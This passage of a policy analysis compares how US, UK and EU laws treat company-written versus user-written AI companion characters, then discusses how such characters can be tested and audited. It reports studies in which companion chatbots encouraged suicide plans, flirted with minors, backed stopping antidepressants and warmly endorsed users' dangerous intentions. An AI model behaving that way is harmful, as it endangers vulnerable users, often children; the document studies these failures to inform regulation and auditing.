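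Applying these laws to Tom would make no sense. He would have to determine strangers' ages, set up parental controls and limit how long children chatted, and the form he filled in gives him no way to do any of this. California also defines a companion chatbot as an AI system, and Tom only supplied a few paragraphs of text for one. A court would almost certainly treat the company as the operator. Still, none of the three laws exempts people who write characters, though a one-sentence exemption would have settled the question.

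The answer is less obvious for users with more control. Someone who rents access to a model, writes one character and puts it on their own website is both the operator and the author. An influencer with one of Meta's creator AIs falls between that person and Tom, because the influencer decides which followers the character answers and which subjects it avoids. Meta still runs the service, but Connecticut's phrase "operates an artificial intelligence companion for" a user might cover the influencer as well.

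### Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) cites the bill as one sign of coming federal enforcement. A year after the bill was introduced, Levy described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". The bill isn't known to have passed, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

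If companions were banned for minors, it would no longer matter for children whether a company or a user created a character. Meta's pause on teenagers' access already has this effect on its own apps. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so Congress might also pass a law that overrides state rules and replaces them with little.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services on which users encounter content from other users. These services must protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, explained how the Act applies to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after the death of Sewell Setzer, and after users had created chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Mondaq's *Chatbots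 and the UK's Online Safety Act* describes those chatbots as "virtual clones".

According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the letter, a service that lets users create chatbots and offer them to other users is a "user-to-user service", and anything those chatbots produce is "user-generated content". The company running the service therefore has duties under the Act for Tom's public Nonna Pia, including for replies that the company's own model generated and Tom never saw.

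The staff-written Nonna Pia may fall outside the Act. *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, by the law firm RPC, summarises Ofcom's later guidance that a chatbot is out of scope if it only talks to users one to one, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A company could therefore write a cook, a sister or a boyfriend for a chat app that meets these conditions and have no duties under the Act for what the characters said.

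A private character, which only its author can use, probably also falls outside the Act, because Ofcom's letter is about chatbots that users make available to others. The British distinction therefore depends on whether a user has shared something with other users, which doesn't exactly match the division between company-designed and user-created characters.

It is hard to tell whether the Act covers several company characters. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act covers a chatbot that is part of a user-to-user service. Messenger is clearly such a service, which suggests that Billie was in scope. But X is one too, and Ofcom said about X's chatbot Grok that pictures and videos a chatbot makes without searching the internet "are not generally in scope". The most likely explanation is that the Act covers the service but not a private conversation with the company's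 own chatbot, because the chatbot's messages aren't content from another user. If someone posted Billie's messages publicly, they would become user-generated content and the Act would apply to the post. xAI's Ani may come under the Act for a different reason, because a company whose chatbot can generate pornography must use "highly effective age assurance".

UK law reverses the American pattern. Under Section 230, a company would want to show that the user was the source of what the user's character said, whereas in the UK the same fact brings the company under the Online Safety Act. The judge in Bouck v. Meta treated what the company's tool had added as Meta's own creation. Ofcom treats text from a model playing a user's public character as the user's content, so the company must guard against it.

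Section 230 in the US and the Online Safety Act in the UK conflict because both were written to decide what websites owe people for what their users post. Congress decided in 1996 that websites should usually not be liable for those posts, while Parliament decided in 2023 that they should have to protect people. Neither law was designed for companies that talk to users through characters they designed themselves. In the US, such a company has no obvious Section 230 defence, so the ordinary law applies. In the UK, it may fall outside Ofcom's rules, but people it harms can still sue under the ordinary law.

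The risk of American lawsuits also gives companies a reason to let users write all the characters, while Ofcom's rules give them a reason to write the characters themselves and remove the sharing button. Neither choice would necessarily make the characters safer.

In February 2026, the British government announced that it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers meet the Act's duties on illegal content. Company-designed and user-created characters would then face the same rules on crimes such as encouraging suicide. The change does less about material that is legal but harmful to children. If the duties to protect children from such material still apply only to user-to-user services, a flirtatious sister written by the company could remain freer to flirt with a 15-year-old than one written by Tom, as long as the flirting was legal.

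### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosts, but less generously than Section 230 does. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal information that a user asked it to store, as long as the host doesn't know about the information and acts quickly once it finds out. If Tom wrote in Nonna Pia's greeting that the butcher Bellini had sold rotten veal, the company would be protected until Bellini complained. It would then have to remove the greeting or risk liability, whereas in the US it could probably ignore his complaint.

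A company that writes such a greeting has no hosting protection, because no user supplied the words. The article also withdraws protection when the user is acting "under the authority or the control of the provider". That exception fits the Meta product leader who made the Taylor Swift characters. Meta explained that the characters were product tests, which would make it very hard for the company to claim in Europe that it was only their host.

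Article 6 doesn't settle who provides a reply that the model generates. Tom asked the company to store a definition, but he didn't provide the story about the veal, which the model invented. A European court would therefore have to decide much the same question as the American courts, and it would have good reason to treat the story as the company's.

The EU's AI Act applies the same disclosure rule to company-designed and user-created characters. Under Article 50, the provider of an AI system that talks to people must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rule took effect in August 2026. The provider is whoever develops the system and offers it under their own name, so the duty belongs to the company even if Tom instructs Nonna Pia to insist that she is human, though his instruction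 would make the duty harder to meet.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more to people who have been hurt. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

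Suppose Leo, who is 13, lives in Lyon and becomes ill from staying up all night talking to Nonna Pia. His parents could claim against the company without finding out who wrote her. If the app was defective because it didn't check his age, Tom's part in the damage wouldn't reduce what the company owed them, since the directive doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party contributes. The company might then try to recover some of the money from Tom under national law.

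The claim would be weaker if the only thing wrong was what Tom had written, because the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Leo's parents would have to argue that the software was defective because it turned Tom's text into an obsessive companion for a child. Judge Conway drew a similar line in Florida between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it.

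Italy has relied on data protection law, which depends little on who wrote a character. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined Luka €5 million over Replika, citing poor age checks, no adequate legal basis for processing users' data, and unclear explanations of what the company did with that data.

Under the EU's data protection rules, the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use people's data. Replika's users choose a name and personality for their companion, but Luka, the company that develops Replika, decides what happens to the conversations. The same reasoning would apply to a service where users write every character, because they have no say in how long the company keeps the characters' messages.

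### The laws compared

| Law | Does the duty depend on who wrote the character? | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Anyone injured by a violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | No, but the penalty might | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Mostly July 2027 |
| New York's 2025 law | Possibly, for general assistants | Attorney general | November 2025 |
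| New York's 2026 law | No | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Probably not, though a company could try the exemption for suppliers | Attorney general | January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes; stricter for characters users share | Ofcom | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, hosting protection | Yes; more lenient for what users typed | Courts, when someone sues | In force |
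| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | National authorities | August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mostly no | Injured people | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Why most of the duties ignore the author

The main argument for treating both kinds of character alike is that most of the new duties concern things only the company can do, such as checking ages, switching off notifications or referring a child in danger to a crisis line. A law that applied these duties to only one kind would leave users of the other with almost no protection, whether they were talking to user-created characters on Character.AI or to the company-designed Ani.

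A child also has no good way to tell the two kinds apart. Even the company may struggle to classify a character when its own software drafted most of the definition and a user pressed "accept". If the rules were lighter for one kind, companies would have a reason to move their riskiest characters into it. For example, they could pay freelancers to write girlfriend characters from ordinary accounts, then promote those characters on the front page.

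The best argument for a distinction is that a company can reasonably be expected to know more about the characters it wrote itself. Meta could have read every word it wrote for its 28 characters before releasing them, but nobody can read hundreds of thousands of new user-written definitions a day. A law that treats both kinds of character alike can still allow for this difference. California and Connecticut mostly require "reasonable measures" or measures that meet industry standards, and a court can expect more care over a character the company wrote. New York's ban on unsafe features is stricter because it has no such qualification.

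### Small hosts

Rules that apply equally to both kinds of character can still cost more to follow for services with user-created characters. A small company that writes six characters can test each of them thoroughly. If it lets the public write characters, it needs filters and staff to handle anything people type. Small companies may decide it's safer to write the characters themselves, which would leave user-created characters to the few companies that can afford to supervise them.

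*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the California bill, records a similar objection from the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups. The group argued that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would cost start-ups disproportionately. The legislature partly agreed. The final law requires assessments before a launch or a major change instead of every year, and it exempts operators with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032.

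The other duties have no such threshold. A volunteer who runs a website where a few dozen people share characters must determine every visitor's age or treat them all as children. That is a heavy burden for a hobby, but a small site could hurt a lonely 13-year-old as easily as a large one could.

A narrower exemption for hosts would make more sense than lighter duties for every user-created character. It could follow the European hosting rule, so that a company isn't liable for a greeting or definition a user typed until someone reports it. The company would still be responsible for age checks, the app's design and what its model adds. Small hosts wouldn't have to read everything in advance, and large ones couldn't blame a character's creator for a story the model wrote.

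### Creative users

From January, a new law will prevent 17-year-olds in New York from rehearsing with a chatbot that plays Juliet, because Juliet is a fictional character with human emotions. The law has no exception for fiction, drama or history lessons. People who write such characters will also lose their teenage audience there, however harmless the characters are.

California's law is less strict as written, because it bans claims that the *chatbot* is human or capable of emotion. A company could argue that Juliet's grief is part of the role, not a claim about the software. It would have more trouble defending Juliet's declarations of love, because operators must also take measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing or simulating" romantic interest in a child.

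The First Amendment may make authorship matter again under these laws. The Assembly committee's staff think the state can restrict an AI that is "operating on its own", since no human's speech is at stake. But they also quote Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who think that when people "meticulously craft" what a model says to reflect their own views, the model may be a conduit for their ideas. A user who has spent months on a character's history and sample dialogue might then have a stronger free speech claim than a company whose model improvises from one sentence.

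The committee's staff thought the bill was safe partly because it mostly targeted statements that would get an adult into legal trouble if made to a child. That fairly describes the rules on sexual material and on encouraging suicide, but not the final law's rule against excessive praise. Doting grandmothers routinely give such praise, and Nonna Pia would too if Tom had written her well.

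## How can each kind of character be tested and audited?

A law that requires "reasonable measures" works only if somebody checks them. The simplest check is a test, in which people or software talk to a character and compare its replies with a rule. An audit also compares the company's records and controls with stated criteria, and either the company or outsiders can carry it out. Tests and audits are much easier with characters the company designed itself, mainly because there are so few of them.

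### A few characters or 100 million

Meta launched 28 characters in 2023. To test them, the company could hold 300 conversations with each, or 8,400 in all, using software to play the users and grade the replies. It could repeat the test at every model update.

Running the same test on Character.AI's reported 100 million characters would take 30 billion conversations, and users add more characters every day. A company with that many characters can only run filters over everything, test a sample properly and respond to reports.

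Filters work well for problems that are visible in a character's definition. A company can quickly search every definition it holds for "suicide" or "licensed physician", but the search will miss a character that has an innocent definition and behaves badly in conversation.

Having few characters helps only if the company tests them against sensible rules, because an audit against a company's own rules can show only whether the company follows them. Ten test conversations would probably have revealed Big sis Billie's flirting, but a tester using Meta's Content Risk Standards would have passed it as romance with an adult.

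### What a clean sample can show

Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 of the 100 million characters, chosen at random, and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all characters break the rules, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a violation.

If an audit of 3,000 randomly sampled characters finds no problems, the 95% upper bound on the share of problem characters is about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number tested. On a platform with 100 million characters, that bound still means up to 100,000 could be problematic.

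| Random characters tested, with no violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violating characters this allows among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true number could also be zero, since the bound gives only the worst case that fits the sample fairly well.

By the same arithmetic, if 1 character in 10,000 breaks the rules, an auditor must test about 30,000 characters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Testing 3,000 gives only about a 26% chance. A company that tests all 28 of its own characters doesn't risk leaving one out of the sample, but it can still miss something a character says only occasionally.

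### Sampling by traffic

An auditor can also sample conversations at random instead of characters. Popular characters then come up more often, so the results can be very different.

Suppose a service has 100 million characters, and 1,000 popular ones share half of all conversations equally. If 100 of those popular characters break the rules in every conversation and no other character ever does, only one character in a million is a violator, and a random sample of 3,000 characters has about a 0.3% chance of including one. But 5% of all conversations are with a violator, so a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about 150 of them.

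The opposite can happen too. Suppose 100,000 obscure characters break the rules, and each has had ten of the service's ten billion conversations. A sample of 3,000 characters would probably include a few of them, whereas a sample of 3,000 conversations would probably include none of theirs.

An auditor should sample conversations both by traffic, which better shows what users experience, and by character, which better shows what the company has allowed on its service. The auditor should also sample children's conversations separately, because a character that is obscure among adults may be popular with 14-year-olds.

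Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that popular characters gave more unsafe answers than other characters on 13 of 16 services, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* reports that about 63% of nearly 1,500 popular Character.AI characters were for romantic or intimate conversation. An auditor who sampled characters without accounting for popularity could easily underestimate how much of the service's use is romantic.

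### Why one character needs many conversations

A model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a character named Nonna Pia insults the user in one conversation in a hundred. An auditor who talks to her once will probably not see an insult, and would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one.

This weakens the evidence from the clean sample of 3,000 characters, because the bound of 0.1% holds only if the auditor would recognise every violating character. If violating characters misbehave in only 1% of conversations and the auditor talks to each character once, the bound rises to about 10%, or ten million characters.

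The test conversations also need to be long. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a test of ten language models playing companions. GPT-4o mini became unsafe in 17% of one-turn conversations and 50% of seven-turn ones. Of all the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the first reply, and 44% were still safe after three turns. The test didn't use live characters, so its rates don't apply to any particular service, but it is a good reason to distrust tests that stop after one question.

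The Consumer Federation of America (2026) saw something similar when it tested therapy characters. As the conversations went on, two characters began to support a user's wish to stop taking antidepressants and supplied a personal plan for reducing the dose. One encouraged the user to disagree with their doctor. A tester who asked about medication only once might have recorded a responsible answer.

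### False alarms

Software can read far more conversations than people can, but it makes mistakes. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested whether 20 language models could identify the harmful conversations among 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The better models were accurate overall, but they struggled to identify manipulation and flagged some harmless conversations.

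Even a low rate of false alarms matters at this scale. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million characters break the rules, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90,000 characters and wrongly flag 999,000, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong. If the company removed everything the filter flagged, it would delete nearly a million characters that users had created within the rules.

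If a person spent a minute on each flag instead, the work would take about nine people a year, which a large company could easily afford. But a minute is only enough to read a short definition, and Nonna Pia's definition wouldn't mention her occasional insults.

Wei and colleagues suggest using software to decide which characters need attention. They trained a model to identify the least safe characters using features such as popularity, occupation and personality. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of unsafe characters it caught. But they left out characters that were only somewhat less safe than average, which made the task easier than sorting a real catalogue. The model would be a reasonable way to choose which characters to test first, but a poor basis for deleting them.

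### What outside tests have found

No published test with usable counts has compared company-designed and user-created characters under the same conditions. Most tests compare services, so we can learn something from them about the company's share of the work but little about whether its own characters are safer than user-created ones.

The largest is by Wei and colleagues. On each of the 16 services, they asked 100 popular characters 50 questions each, then put the same 5,000 questions to 100 other characters from the service's default list. The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, illegal activity and manipulation, and software graded the answers. On average, 65.1% of the characters' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from about 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland, and Character.AI was among the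 safer services.

The researchers chose especially difficult questions, so these rates don't describe ordinary chat. They also opened a new conversation for each question, so the results don't cover long relationships. The default lists aren't random samples of a catalogue, because the company decides what goes on them. The researchers also acknowledge that a villain may count as unsafe just for speaking in character, without harming anyone.

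These figures aren't broken down by who wrote each character, but they show that a character's definition does affect safety, because characters on the same service differed more than chance would explain. Cruel or vain characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their service's average, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points less often. The safest and least safe services differed by about 41 points. This suggests that the layers a company controls matter more than the personality a user writes, though different services also attract different characters.

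A test from Singapore supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general assistants. Another model checked the replies for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a suicide plan or taking the place of professional care.

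| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully scored almost the same as the best friend, though one would expect it to be far worse, and the therapist did worse than either. All three ran on the same Character.AI model, so the similar scores are probably due to the model or something else they shared. This isn't conclusive, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, and the general assistants weren't playing characters. A better test would have given the bully's definition to GPT-5.5.

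The grading also calls for caution. GPT-5.4, which graded the conversations, comes from the company that makes GPT-5.5, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour some makers' models. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, and only four agreed with the one for taking the place of professional care. The researchers revised their definitions after the review. Taking the place of professional care was also the behaviour that rose most among the companion apps when the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. The researchers scored the three characters separately but didn't analyse them by who wrote them.

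In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Juneja and Lomidze ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios, first on Replika and then on Character.AI. On Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. In many of these, the character warmly agreed with a user who expressed a dangerous belief or intention. The figure isn't comparable with Liao and colleagues' higher percentages, because it counts single replies and theirs count whole conversations about suicide. Neither study compared characters by who created them.

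### Tests with children's accounts

Campaign groups have mostly tested what a child would encounter. ParentsTogether Action (2025), with Heat Initiative, had adults talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, they recorded 669 sexual, manipulative, violent or racist interactions, which works out to about one every four and a half minutes.

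The count is strong evidence that a teenager could easily find such material on the service in 2025. It is weaker evidence of what an average teenager encountered, because the testers were looking for harm and 50 characters are a tiny part of the catalogue. The groups didn't separate the characters by who created them. Disney cited the groups' findings in its letter to Character.AI.

Common Sense Media tested both kinds of product in April 2025. Its assessment covered Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Snapchat's chatbot, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law assessment says* (2025). In *AI Companions Decoded*, the nonprofit reported that teenagers could easily get round age limits and that the companions gave dangerous advice. It rated Character.AI's overall risk as "Unacceptable".

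According to Egypt Independent, Replika and Nomi replied that their services are only for adults, and Character.AI said it had recently added protections for young people. Those replies don't really address the finding about age limits, since a service for adults still has to keep children out.

A rating for a whole product helps parents decide whether to allow an app, but it doesn't show who wrote the characters that caused the trouble. Common Sense Media's later test of Grok covered only xAI's own companions, so it provides no comparison with user-created characters.

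| Test | What it covered | Did it separate the two kinds? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 200 characters on each of 16 services | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Three Character.AI characters, Replika and four assistants | No |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Replika and Character.AI | No |
| *CompanionSafe* | Ten models, with no live characters | No |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2026 | Therapy characters | No |
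| ParentsTogether Action | 50 Character.AI characters | No |
| Common Sense Media, April 2025 | Four products | No; it assessed whole products |
| Common Sense Media, Grok | xAI's companions | No; company-designed characters only |

The Wall Street Journal's 2025 investigation of Meta comes closest to comparing company-designed and user-created characters. The user-created characters seemed worse, but the state officials who described the investigation gave no counts.

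A company could compare the two kinds of character quite cheaply. It could enter its staff's definition of Nonna Pia into the users' tool, then hold 300 identical opening conversations with each version. If the replies differed by more than chance, the company would know it was running the two kinds under different filters or prompts. It could then run a few hundred staff and user definitions under the same settings to find out how much the writers' choices matter. Outsiders usually can't run these tests because companies don't publish their own characters' definitions.

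### The FTC's questions

The Federal Trade Commission asked who made each character. On 10 September 2025 it resolved to demand information from companies that offer AI companions. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission was conducting a study and hadn't accused the companies of breaking the law.

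The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required each company to name every character available to users and say whether the company or a user had created it. The company also had to explain how far its staff, users or both determined a character's profile, style and replies. For the 25 most popular characters in each age group, it had to describe the system prompts, filters and other data that shaped them.

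The commission asked for the company's rules for reviewing, testing and approving a new character, "whether created by You or a User". It wanted to know which harms the company had looked for before releasing its product, which safeguards it had rejected and why, and the job titles of the people who approved each release. It also asked how the company had decided how much sexual conversation to allow, how many complaints it received each month, and what concerns, if any, employees had raised.

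These are the right questions. If Meta answered them fully, the commission should know how Meta approved Billie, and perhaps what her system prompt said. Character.AI would have had to list 100 million names to answer the first question literally, though the order allowed companies to negotiate a narrower search.

The companies had 45 days to answer, but the commission isn't known to have published any findings by early December 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned at the start that such studies often take years. In September 2026 the commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), but nothing public connects that investigation with the companion study.

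Even if the FTC finishes its study, the public may not learn much about particular companies, because the FTC promised to report confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form. Readers might learn that some companies never test user-created characters, but not which ones.

### Audit and reporting duties in state law

Of the states discussed here, California requires the most checking and reporting from companies that run companion chatbots. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

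The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that the company detects distress well or that many users are in distress. It also won't show which characters those users were talking to, or who wrote those characters.

SB 1119 lets one risk assessment cover "a comparable set" of companions, so the quality of an assessment of user-created characters will depend on which characters the operator samples. An operator that tested a few cooks and teachers and called the whole catalogue comparable would learn very little about characters written as jealous girlfriends. An auditor should ask how the operator drew the sample and whether it included the characters children use most.

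The law's audits don't apply to operators with revenue under $500 million until 2032. Character.AI is very unlikely to have reached that threshold, since its platform is being sold for far less. Unless the law counts a new owner's other revenue, the best-known service for user-created characters could avoid audits for years, while Meta would not. Large companies with a few characters of their own may therefore face audits before services with millions of user-created characters, even though those services are much harder to check.

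New York and Connecticut rely on their attorneys general for enforcement, which usually begins after somebody complains. This makes it a weak substitute for regular checks.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder without protecting children. She prefers transparency, industry standards and narrower safeguards. Her worry is reasonable for audits, since a company that had to count violations in ten different ways would spend its money on counting. It also supports having one standard report, which could include the author of each character at almost no extra cost.

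### The records an auditor would need

Tests show how a character behaves now, but an auditor needs records to find out why it behaved as it did two years ago. The company has nearly all of those records for both kinds of character.

| Record | Company-designed character | User-created character |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the definition, with dates | Company | Company, if it kept them; the creator may have copies |
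| Reasons for creating the character | Company's plans, drafts and emails | Mostly the creator |
| Approval before release | Company | Company, if it reviewed the character |
| Changes to the system prompt, filters and model | Company | Company |
| Test results | Company | Company, if it tested the character |
| Ranking, promotion and traffic by age | Company | Company |
| Complaints, and what the company did about them | Company | Company; the creator may never hear of them |
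| Conversations | Company and the person chatting | Company and the person chatting |

Records like these would settle several disputes quickly. Dated versions of the Daenerys character would show who wrote her and whether her jealousy was in the definition. A log of prompt changes would show whether Meta instructed the Billie character to flirt. In Kentucky's case, complaint logs could show how many people had written to Character.AI about dangerous replies before the user who emailed in March 2025, and whether anyone had acted on those complaints.

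An auditor shouldn't rely on the account name alone to identify a character's author. To find characters like the Meta product leader's Taylor Swift "parodies", the auditor would have to compare creators' accounts with lists of the company's employees and contractors.

Outsiders can see only a small part of how user-created characters are defined. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*, studied 2.1 million greetings written by about a million users, but Wei and colleagues note that most characters' full definitions are hidden.

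Conversations are the most useful record and the most private. Auditors can often work without users' names, and can limit their reading to the messages around a possible violation. But people tell these characters about their health, their families and their sex lives, so removing their names may not be enough to hide who they are.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made auditing harder. The data for sale included conversations linked to users' profiles and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Those scores could be important evidence because they may show which users the company had identified as being in trouble. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knew how the company had built the models.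 An auditor would want to know that too, since a model's training can explain behaviour that a character's definition doesn't.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in November that the standard sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions for a buyer. The judge can still add terms when he rules on the sale. The company later promised to keep under-18s' data out of the sale, which protects the children's privacy, but if somebody then deletes the data, the best evidence of what the characters said to them will be gone. The court could prevent this by having a neutral party keep a sealed copy for lawsuits and regulators.

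The records could also end up with different owners. If the buyer gets the character definitions and adult conversations while the bankrupt company keeps its old emails and test results, an auditor will have to ask the buyer what a character said and the bankrupt company who approved it.
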